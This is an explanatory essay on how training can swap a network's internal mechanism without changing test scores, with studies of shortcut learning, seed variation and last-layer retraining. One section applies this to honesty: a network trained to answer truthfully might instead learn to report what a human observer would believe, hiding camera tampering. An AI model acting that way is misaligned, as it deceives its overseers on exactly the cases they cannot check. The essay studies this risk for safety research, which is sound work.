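# Mechanism swaps in neural networks that leave training performance unchanged and alter off-distribution behaviour

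## What training data fixes about a network and what it leaves open

A mechanism swap happens when training replaces the internal computation that determines a neural network's output with a different one. Two computations can produce the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs elsewhere. If training replaces one with the other, the network's scores on familiar inputs stay the same while its answers to unfamiliar inputs change. The subject is part of both the study of how networks generalise and AI safety, where people want to know whether behaviour they checked on one set of inputs will hold on another.

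### How training produces a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. In an image model, early layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). These features are learned rather than programmed by hand. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

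The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over examples. The simplest version is the fraction of wrong answers, but most training uses a smoother version that also penalises low confidence in the right answer. A training step takes a batch of examples, works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Apart from general pressures such as weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, nothing else moves the weights, so the data cannot correct anything that does not affect the loss.

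A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment during training. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's chance elements, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), with nine new seeds for each size. Each run had 143,000 steps, with 1,024 stretches of text per step, and produced 154 checkpoints. Models of the same size mostly ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small models get many of these questions wrong, so two of them can have the same accuracy while missing different questions.

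### Three sets of inputs

The training sample is the set of examples the network trained on. The training distribution is the source of those examples, and it also includes examples the source could have produced but didn't. Off-distribution inputs are those the source never or almost never produces. Papers often write ID for on-distribution and OOD for off-distribution. They also use the term distribution shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a difference between the training and test distributions.

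Suppose a collection of animal photographs almost always shows cows on grass. Ten thousand of these photographs form the training sample, and the rest are unseen examples from the same distribution. A photograph of a cow on a beach is off-distribution, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) report in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that image classifiers have failed on such pictures.

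An ordinary held-out test uses examples the network has not seen, but they come from the same distribution as the training data because practitioners split one dataset at random. The test catches a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that both work across that distribution. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify the images in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position. A plain three-layer network scored well on held-out images but fell to random guessing once the experimenters moved the objects, because it had used position. A convolutional network could not have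 used position because it processes every part of an image in the same way, so here the architecture ruled out a rule that the training data allowed.

A larger held-out test from the same source does little to show how a network will behave off-distribution. If one photograph in ten thousand shows a cow off grass, a network that misclassifies only those photographs still scores 99.99 per cent. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states formally that the training objective leaves off-distribution performance open by definition, because training estimates the loss only on in-distribution data. This is called underspecification. Many different trained networks meet the training and test criteria equally well but can behave very differently in use, as *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents in fields from medical imaging to language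 processing.

### Red circles and blue squares

The smallest useful example has two shapes and two colours. In training, every circle is red and requires the answer A, and every square is blue and requires the answer B. The network can get every answer right with a rule based on shape (circle means A, square means B) or one based on colour (red means A, blue means B).

| Input | Does the training distribution produce it? | Answer under the shape rule | Answer under the colour rule |
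|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Yes | A | A |
| Blue square | Yes | B | B |
| Red square | No | B | A |
| Blue circle | No | A | B |

Red circles and blue squares are ambiguous inputs because both rules give the same answer on them, so a network's score on them cannot be used to determine which rule it follows. Red squares and blue circles are disambiguating inputs, on which the rules give different answers. If the designer meant the network to sort shapes, shape is the core feature, which is tied to the intended answer everywhere, and colour is a shortcut feature, which predicts the answer only on the training distribution. The intended feature cannot be identified from the training images and labels, because they could have been the same if the designer had wanted to sort colours.

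With four kinds of input and two possible answers, there are sixteen complete rules. The training examples fix the answers in the top two rows of the table, which eliminates twelve of them. The remaining four are the shape rule, the colour rule, a rule that answers A only to red circles, and a rule that answers B only to blue squares. Real inputs vary in far more than two ways, and the number of remaining rules grows accordingly.

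Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, based an experiment on this kind of table. They trained networks on images in which colour, shape and other attributes each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on the missing combinations. They argue formally that the weight settings that follow colour everywhere all fit the training data, as do those that follow shape everywhere. No weight setting belongs to both groups, because a network cannot give both answers to a red square. Fitting the training data therefore restricts a network to a large set of solutions without determining which one it reaches.

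Scimeca and colleagues trained three quite different architectures, each from ten random starting points, on images of simple geometric objects in which colour and the other attributes predicted the label equally well. All three architectures relied mainly on colour. Two of them scored near 100 per cent when the experimenters counted colour as the correct answer, and about 33 per cent, the chance level for three classes, when they counted any other attribute. Since the data did not favour colour, the bias towards it must have come from something else.

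The outcome can also vary with the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed, and then gave them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went to the line and others went to the gem, and their navigation skills remained mostly intact.

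### What counts as a mechanism

Here, a mechanism is the internal computation by which a network gets from input to output, identified by which features of the input it uses and how. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition and tests for mechanisms by changing one attribute of the inputs at a time and checking whether the loss rises. Two networks are mechanistically similar if the set of changes that don't raise the loss is the same for both. Lubana and colleagues added a small box to ordinary photographs, at a position that indicated the correct class. When they randomised the box's position, networks trained on photographs with the box lost much of their accuracy, while networks trained without it lost none.

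Different weights can implement the same mechanism. The output of a layer of hidden units, the units between input and output, is a sum with one term per unit. Each term has the form a·σ(w·x + b), where x is the input, w and b are the unit's incoming weights and offset, σ is a fixed function and a is the outgoing weight. Because the order of terms doesn't affect a sum, swapping two units together with all their weights changes the list of weights but not the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) introduces the subject with this example. A layer of 100 distinct units has about 10 to the power 158 such reorderings. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) adds that, for a common class of σ, doubling w and b and halving a also leaves the function unchanged. These equivalences hold for every possible input,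 including off-distribution ones, so moving between such weight settings is never a mechanism swap.

Training runs also produce networks that are equivalent in a looser sense. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) from different random seeds to predict a four-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The weights of the three networks had almost nothing in common. But each network's 64-dimensional internal state contained a three-dimensional part that was enough on its own to preserve accuracy, and removing that part reduced accuracy to chance. The three parts encoded nearly the same information in different coordinates, and the dynamics within each closely matched those of the chain.

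Some internal differences are hard to classify as mechanism swaps. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer, by replacing a group's activity with its activity on another sequence and checking whether the output changed to match. The group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In ten recurrent networks, its size changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. This is direct evidence that a network can reorganise internally without a change in accuracy. It is weaker evidence of a mechanism swap, because three units can carry the same odd-or-even feature that two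 carried before and give the same answer on every input. He, Wu and colleagues use "mechanism" for the finer internal detail, but a reorganisation matters for off-distribution behaviour only if it changes some of the network's answers.

A mechanism swap occurs when a different mechanism starts to determine a network's output during training, whether or not the earlier one disappears. Suppose a network follows colour at step 50,000 and shape at step 60,000. At both checkpoints it scores 100 per cent on the training sample and on held-out red circles and blue squares, but its answer to a red square changes from A to B. At step 60,000 the network may still contain everything it needs to detect colour, but little of this now affects the output. Unlike this swap, grokking shows up on an ordinary held-out test as it happens, because the network jumps late in training from fitting only the training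 sample to answering unseen examples of the same task correctly.

### Dispositions, and honesty in particular

The word disposition comes from philosophy, where the stock examples are fragility and solubility. On the traditional analysis, which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* traces in its recent form to Rudolf Carnap's work of the 1930s, calling a glass vase fragile implies that it would shatter or crack if someone dropped or knocked it. The vase can be fragile even if no one ever drops it, and watching it on its shelf gives little idea whether it is. For an AI system, a disposition, such as honesty or accepting correction, is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones that have not come up.

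The shape-and-colour problem could also arise when people train a network to be honest. Friedl and colleagues (2026) define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world, and note that this may be hard to achieve when the questions concern things the human cannot observe. The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by ARC, the Alignment Research Center. A network predicts what a security camera will show, and people train it to answer questions about what is really happening, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The network could learn to report what its own internal prediction implies, or what a person watching the video would conclude. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes this as the choice between telling the truth and telling the questioner what the questioner thinks is the truth. If the training questions all concern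 scenes that people judge correctly, both rules score perfectly. They give different answers when someone has tampered with the camera and the picture looks normal, but the network's internal state represents the tampering.

The comparison is limited because honesty can be harder to test. Anyone can draw a red square and see which answer the network gives. In the troubling cases, a disambiguating input for honesty is one where no person can tell what the true answer is, so testers have trouble both producing the input and marking the result.

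*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues from underspecification that standard testing cannot by itself give assurance of safety, because two networks with equal training performance may compute their outputs in different ways and so generalise differently. That part of the argument compares two finished networks, whereas a mechanism swap concerns one network at two moments. It therefore leaves open whether a network can pass from one rule to the other during ordinary training with no visible change in its scores. The table of shapes and colours shows only that the data would permit this. Even a demonstrated swap in a small network would not show that something people care about in an AI system, such as its honesty, could depend on which rule is in use. That would also require that either of two mechanisms can produce what looks like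 honesty on familiar inputs, and that further training can move a system between them.

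## Networks with equal test scores that extrapolate differently

Real networks seldom differ as cleanly as the shape rule and the colour rule. Two networks may disagree on a few familiar inputs and on an unknown share of unfamiliar ones. Simple mathematics shows how far their disagreement rate on familiar inputs limits the rate on unfamiliar ones.

### How much agreement on familiar inputs guarantees

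Suppose two networks disagree on a fraction e of inputs from the training distribution P. The total variation distance between P and a new distribution Q is the most that the probability of any set of inputs can differ between them. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The inputs on which the networks disagree have probability e under P, so they have probability at most e plus the distance under Q. If e is 0.001 and the distance is 0.3, the networks may disagree on up to 30.1 per cent of inputs from Q. Nearly all of this bound comes from the distance, so closer agreement on P would hardly lower it.

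Another bound is often tighter when Q only changes how common the familiar inputs are. If no input is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, the networks disagree on at most a fraction B × e of the inputs from Q. With e = 0.001 and B = 50, that is 5 per cent. This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because Q's extra weight could fall on exactly the inputs where the networks disagree. For the same e, the bound reaches 100 per cent at B = 1,000 and is no longer informative.

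Neither bound helps with inputs that have zero probability under P. A red square never occurs in training, so no finite B covers it, and a Q of red squares and blue circles is at distance 1 from P. Two networks could agree on every input the training distribution can produce (e = 0) and still disagree on every input from Q.

In practice testers also have to estimate e. If they find no disagreement on 10,000 random test inputs, they can be 95 per cent confident only that e is below about 0.0003. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than agreement that e is small, since two networks that each get 84 per cent of answers right could disagree on up to 32 per cent of inputs.

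The bounds allow networks to diverge but do not establish whether training produces networks that do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour and colleagues, uses a simulated epidemic to show how this can happen. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Later, as fewer people remain susceptible, the size of the peak depends on β times D. This product is 3 in the first case, where about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and 1.4 in the second, where under 5 per cent is. In the paper's own simulation,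 the value of D at which fitting started determined the forecast.

### A hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found the same problem in a language task. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times, each time training it further to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the output layer. On the standard held-out test, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

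The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It fails when the first sentence is "the doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across the runs, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

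A run that scored 0 followed the shortcut every time. Even the best run was only modestly above chance. The runs therefore differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut, and none had clearly learned the grammatical rule. The runs were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. On the standard test, pairs of runs agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of examples, so e is about 0.069. The B-times-e bound therefore permits complete disagreement once some inputs are 15 times as common as they were in training.

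Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that these runs form two clusters. They blended the weights of pairs of runs in varying proportions and measured each blend's loss on the standard test. If the loss rises between two runs, the runs lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, the surface formed by the loss over all possible weight settings. They found little or no rise between runs in the same cluster and a ridge of higher loss between the clusters.

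Runs in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. Runs in the larger one did better on the word-overlap pairs but tended to use a shortcut based on grammatical structure, such as concluding from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Neither group learned the intended rule. The clusters also differed somewhat in their standard scores, so those scores partly indicated which strategy a run had learned. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters among networks fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

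### Stress tests in vision, language and medicine

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same variation across many applications. They distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. In their example of a conflict, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflect the doctors' judgment, which may draw on information missing from the picture, so a network needs them to get the best score on such data. A network that stopped using them would lose accuracy on the standard test. A mechanism swap that leaves scores unchanged is therefore possible only under underspecification.

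A stress test measures behaviour that the standard test does not. It may compare accuracy across subgroups, use data from a different source, or alter an input in a way that should not affect the answer. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. A run's standard accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered images. Pairs of runs disagreed on 16 per cent of the standard images and on 51 per cent of images showing objects in unusual settings. Part of the higher disagreement is due to the difficulty of those images, since the runs got only 26 per cent of them right and two networks that are both wrong can give different answers.

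The same researchers fine-tuned BERT to score how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they then compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The correlation between a network's similarity scores and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs, although all the runs did about equally well on the task itself. A network therefore did not need to rely on a stereotype to do well, and its task performance did not reveal whether it relied on one.

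The medical evidence is stronger for eye disease than for skin conditions. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina differed only in their random initialization for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not fully explain the difference. For skin conditions, the variation looked systematic for only one skin type, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

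Fifteen networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records and scored within a narrow range. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between networks. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, the changes reversed many decisions, but the reversals in one network were mostly for different patients or at different times than those in the other.

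Networks with the same true accuracy can score differently on a finite test set by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) separated this chance variation from real differences between networks. Over 1,000 runs of an image classifier, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on the training distribution and 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same kinds of object. The runs were therefore nearly equal in accuracy on familiar images but varied about seven times as much on the sketches. Even the differences on sketches were small, far below the 66-point range on HANS.

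Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) calculated in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* that if medical imaging scores vary by about 1 per cent between seeds, one method's 1 per cent lead over another is highly likely to be a false finding, however large the test. But they took the 1 per cent variation from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, and on Jordan's analysis some of it would be sampling noise.

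### When familiar accuracy does predict unfamiliar accuracy

There is, however, a large body of evidence that networks which do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, and by a predictable amount. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a new one. They rescaled both axes so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes about 2. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected set of the same kind, accuracy on CIFAR-10 accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new set. Changing the architecture, the amount of data or the length of training moved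 a model along the same line.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model. Inputs from two classes form two round clouds. The new distribution multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the clouds' width by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. On the rescaled axes, a linear classifier's new accuracy is close to its old accuracy times α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 97.7 per cent accuracy falls to about 92 per cent. The error in this prediction shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows, but only if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. If someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, their accuracies may no longer fall on a line.

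Testers choose inputs such as HANS examples and red squares to distinguish between particular rules. The two bodies of evidence are therefore partly compatible, because a network's average accuracy under a shift unrelated to its weaknesses can be predictable while its answers to a specific kind of input are not.

The WILDS benchmark is harder to reconcile with the BERT result because its shifts come from real applications. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets whose test data come from new hospitals, cameras, users or regions, or from particular subgroups. They excluded two datasets whose off-distribution scores came from small subgroups and so varied more. On the rest, the average standard deviation between repeated runs was 2.6 points off-distribution and 2.0 points on-distribution. They suggest that the gap may be small because each dataset includes training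 data from several sources and because they selected models on off-distribution examples. If so, collecting more varied data can reduce underspecification, at least for the kinds of variation people think to include.

### Where the relation fails or reverses

An average over datasets can hide exceptions such as Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset in which networks detect tumours in tissue images. The off-distribution images come from a hospital absent from training. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent on the new one. The shift came largely from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue, and nobody designed it to defeat a particular shortcut.

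Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where networks with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. For Camelyon17, they retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each to use different features. Among the networks that were most accurate on familiar hospitals, those with higher accuracy there tended to have lower accuracy on the new hospital. This pattern was faint under ordinary training and obvious with the penalty, so finding it depends partly on looking at networks that ordinary training seldom produces. But they also found the pattern, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets without using the penalty.

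Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the reversals because of how they sampled networks. When the team plotted only the Camelyon17 networks trained for ten passes, with all seeds together, the falling line became vertical because the networks had nearly equal familiar accuracy but widely varying unfamiliar accuracy. This pattern indicates underspecification, whereas a falling line means that a feature that raises familiar accuracy misleads elsewhere, which is the structural conflict seen with the ink marks.

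Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that a reversal can occur when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many nuisance features, which carry no information about the right answer. A network can use these features to fit the wrong labels, and it then makes mistakes when the features vary in a new way. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting off-distribution error.

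Average accuracy can hide a failure caused by a shortcut, even within the training distribution. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, land birds mostly appear on land backgrounds and water birds on water. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that ordinary training reaches only 57.3 per cent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. By the end of training, the loss no longer separates the exceptions in the training sample from the typical pictures. According to Kumar, the network handles the typical pictures with one shared rule and fits the exceptions individually. Small changes to the inputs flip its answers far more often on the exceptions than on the typical pictures. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and give them more weight, which raised accuracy on the worst combination to 80.8 per cent.

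Selecting models on unusual examples, as Koh and colleagues did, works less well when such examples are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that accuracy averaged over groups on the selection data substantially overestimated accuracy on the final test, and was sometimes higher for the wrong settings. With only two examples of a rare group, a long search can find a model that gets both right by luck.

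### Large language models

The most direct evidence for language models suggests that loss on general text predicts loss on test questions. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints from newly trained and public models. It found that y ≈ K(x − E₁)^κ + E₂ fitted well, where x is a model's loss on general text and y is its loss on the correct answers to test questions. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, while changing the architecture moved it little and changing the model's size or training settings hardly moved it at all. Two models trained on the same text to a similar loss should therefore have closely matched test losses, even if one is a transformer and the other has a very different architecture.

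This is good evidence about broad ability but much weaker evidence about mechanisms. The researchers had no matched pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, so they compared general text with common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also measured average losses, which can be the same for two models that give different individual answers.

The size of the drop also depends on the kind of shift. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports a task on which accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 83 when the language changed and to 71 when the wording of the prompts changed. On another task, longer inputs lowered accuracy only from 97 per cent to 96. These figures are compatible with a linear relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy, since each shift could have its own line. But testers cannot predict the drop from the score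 on familiar data unless they have already measured other models under the same shift.

### Differences between runs and changes within one

Most of this evidence compares separately trained networks, and the few results that follow a network through training are mixed. Miller and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks after every pass through the data and found that they stayed on the line relating familiar to unfamiliar accuracy. Teney and colleagues saw unfamiliar accuracy fall during training, but familiar accuracy changed as well. Juneja and colleagues tracked paraphrase classifiers during fine-tuning. Some that relied on the shortcut and lay near the boundary between clusters drifted towards the better-generalising cluster, while those near the centre of a cluster settled further into it. The drift is the closest of these results to a mechanism swap, but it is a movement in weight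 space, and the networks that settled show that more training need not cause such a drift. Variation between seeds shows that the same data and procedure can produce either of two rules, but a network that has learned one may never switch to the other.

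## Shortcut and core features inside the same network

A network that already computed the features behind two rules would need little new learning to switch from one to the other. Research on shortcut learning has found that many networks do compute both sets of features.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, analyse an idealised network whose answer is the sign of a·C + b·S. C and S are the answers, +1 or −1, that the core feature and the shortcut indicate, and the positive numbers a and b are the strengths of those features. On an ambiguous input C and S are equal, so the strengths don't affect the answer. On a disambiguating input C and S differ, and the stronger feature determines the answer. If training lowered b from 3 to 1 while a stayed at 2, the network would change its answer to every disambiguating input and to no ambiguous one, without learning a new feature or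 losing an old one.

### Simplicity bias and availability

Ordinary training favours simple features, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one experiment, they placed a handwritten 0 above every car image and a handwritten 1 above every truck image. The digit was the simpler feature, but the vehicle was nearly as informative, and one network reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on vehicles alone. To find out which half of the image the trained networks used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Accuracy fell to chance in all four architectures when the digits were scrambled, while scrambling the vehicles had essentially no effect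 on the networks' outputs.

The bias towards simple features can even lower accuracy on the training distribution. In a synthetic task, Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple feature that allowed 95 per cent accuracy and many complex ones that each allowed 100 per cent. The networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent. When the researchers removed that feature, the same architectures learned the complex ones and scored 100 per cent.

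Simplicity is one of several properties that make a feature easy to use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability mainly by amplification, which multiplies a feature's contribution to the input by a constant. Some reliance on a shortcut is justified when the shortcut carries information about the label, so they measured a network's bias as how much more it relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would.

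When both features had a predictivity of 90 per cent, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks and very small in networks without nonlinear units. For a wide network with one hidden layer of a common type of nonlinear unit, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. At 90 per cent predictivity μ is 1.28, and at 85 per cent it is 1.04. By this rule, a shortcut with 85 per cent predictivity outweighs a core feature with 90 per cent once the shortcut's amplification is about 24 per cent greater. Because the derivation rests on simplifying assumptions, the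 rule predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. An image classifier trained on pictures of a circle and a square relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably than the smaller shape's colour. Availability and reliability are harder to separate outside such designs. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation with the label.

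### The order of learning

Qiu and colleagues tracked both features through training. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. In one task, the core feature was the product of ten particular entries, and this product always gave the label. The shortcut was the product of four other entries, which matched the label on 90% of the examples. The networks learned the shortcut first and the core feature later.

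Once the network has learned the shortcut, learning the core feature reduces the loss by less, because the loss is already low on most examples. In the idealised analysis, the push towards the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.36 when λ is 0.9, about 0.04 when λ is 0.99, and zero when the shortcut is always right. Even when λ was 0.99, networks trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

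The network changes mechanism within one training run, but an ordinary held-out test would reveal the change. The training distribution includes examples on which the shortcut and core features disagree, so accuracy rises from about 90 per cent to 100 as the network comes to rely on the core feature.

The networks usually kept the shortcut after the change. Almost all the hidden units that had learned the shortcut stayed with it, while others learned the core feature. The shortcut's strength b does not fall to zero because the shortcut still lowers the loss by adding confidence on the 90 per cent of examples where it is right. With no core feature, the value of b that minimises the loss is log(λ/(1 − λ)), or about 2.2. As the core feature grows strong, the best value falls only to about half of that. But when λ was about 0.6, the shortcut faded as the networks learned the core feature.

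Networks do not always learn the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues found that they learned both features at the same time in tasks where each feature has easy and hard parts. By contrast, *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a two-layer network quickly learns the shortcut while its response to the core feature barely changes from its starting value.

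### Retraining the last layer

The best-known evidence that networks hold both features comes from Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures that Kumar also used. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how the dataset's makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of forest, lake or ocean. Networks learn to tell water birds from land birds, and 95 per cent of each kind appear on the matching background in training. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of pictures for each combination of bird type and background.

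| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

A network that used only the background would get 95 per cent of the training pictures right and every picture in the two mismatched groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, as Kumar did.

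Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on the training pictures in the usual way. They then discarded its last layer, which combines the features from earlier layers into an answer, and froze the rest. They trained a new last layer on validation pictures, using equal numbers from all four groups. The smallest group has 133 pictures, so each balanced set had 532. They did this with ten random balanced sets and averaged the resulting weights.

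Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training picture, reached 91.4 per cent. The new last layer could only combine features that the frozen layers already computed. The network must therefore have had good features for recognising birds, and its original last layer had given them too little weight relative to the background.

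A test on plain grey backgrounds supports this reading. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on a version of the data in which every bird matched its background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test pictures and 94 per cent on birds against grey. The network's output for a picture was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the idealised network.

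These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned their bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on networks trained from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training images, networks given a new last layer classified the lower half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, the original networks scored 0 per cent on the worst group. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy if the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. A network can thus learn a core feature even when the shortcut always matches the label in training, but it may not if the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

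*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared training methods on image and language tasks and found that ordinary training produced features nearly as useful as those from methods designed to prevent shortcuts.

Reweighting features usually changed the scores on familiar data too. On Waterbirds, average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1 per cent to 94.2. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a shortcut for predicting "contradiction", average accuracy fell only from 82.8 per cent to 82.1, while worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9 to 74.7. Changing the last layer can therefore substantially alter behaviour on unusual inputs while barely changing average accuracy.

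The balance of the new data caused the change. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the proportions of the groups and found significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. These experiments show that a small part of a network can control which feature the network uses, but they give little reason to expect a swap when the data stay the same.

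Retraining only the last layer can leave much of a network's reliance on a feature in place. Some networks trained on ImageNet classify most objects by texture when texture and shape conflict. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures, the share of conflicting images it classified by shape rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. When the whole network is trained on those images, the share is 81.4 per cent.

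### Decodable features and used features

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a feature from a network's internal state. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network's output may not depend on it. For example, the answers of the networks that scored 0 per cent on stacked images followed the digit on top, although a new last layer could read the lower half from the same internal state.

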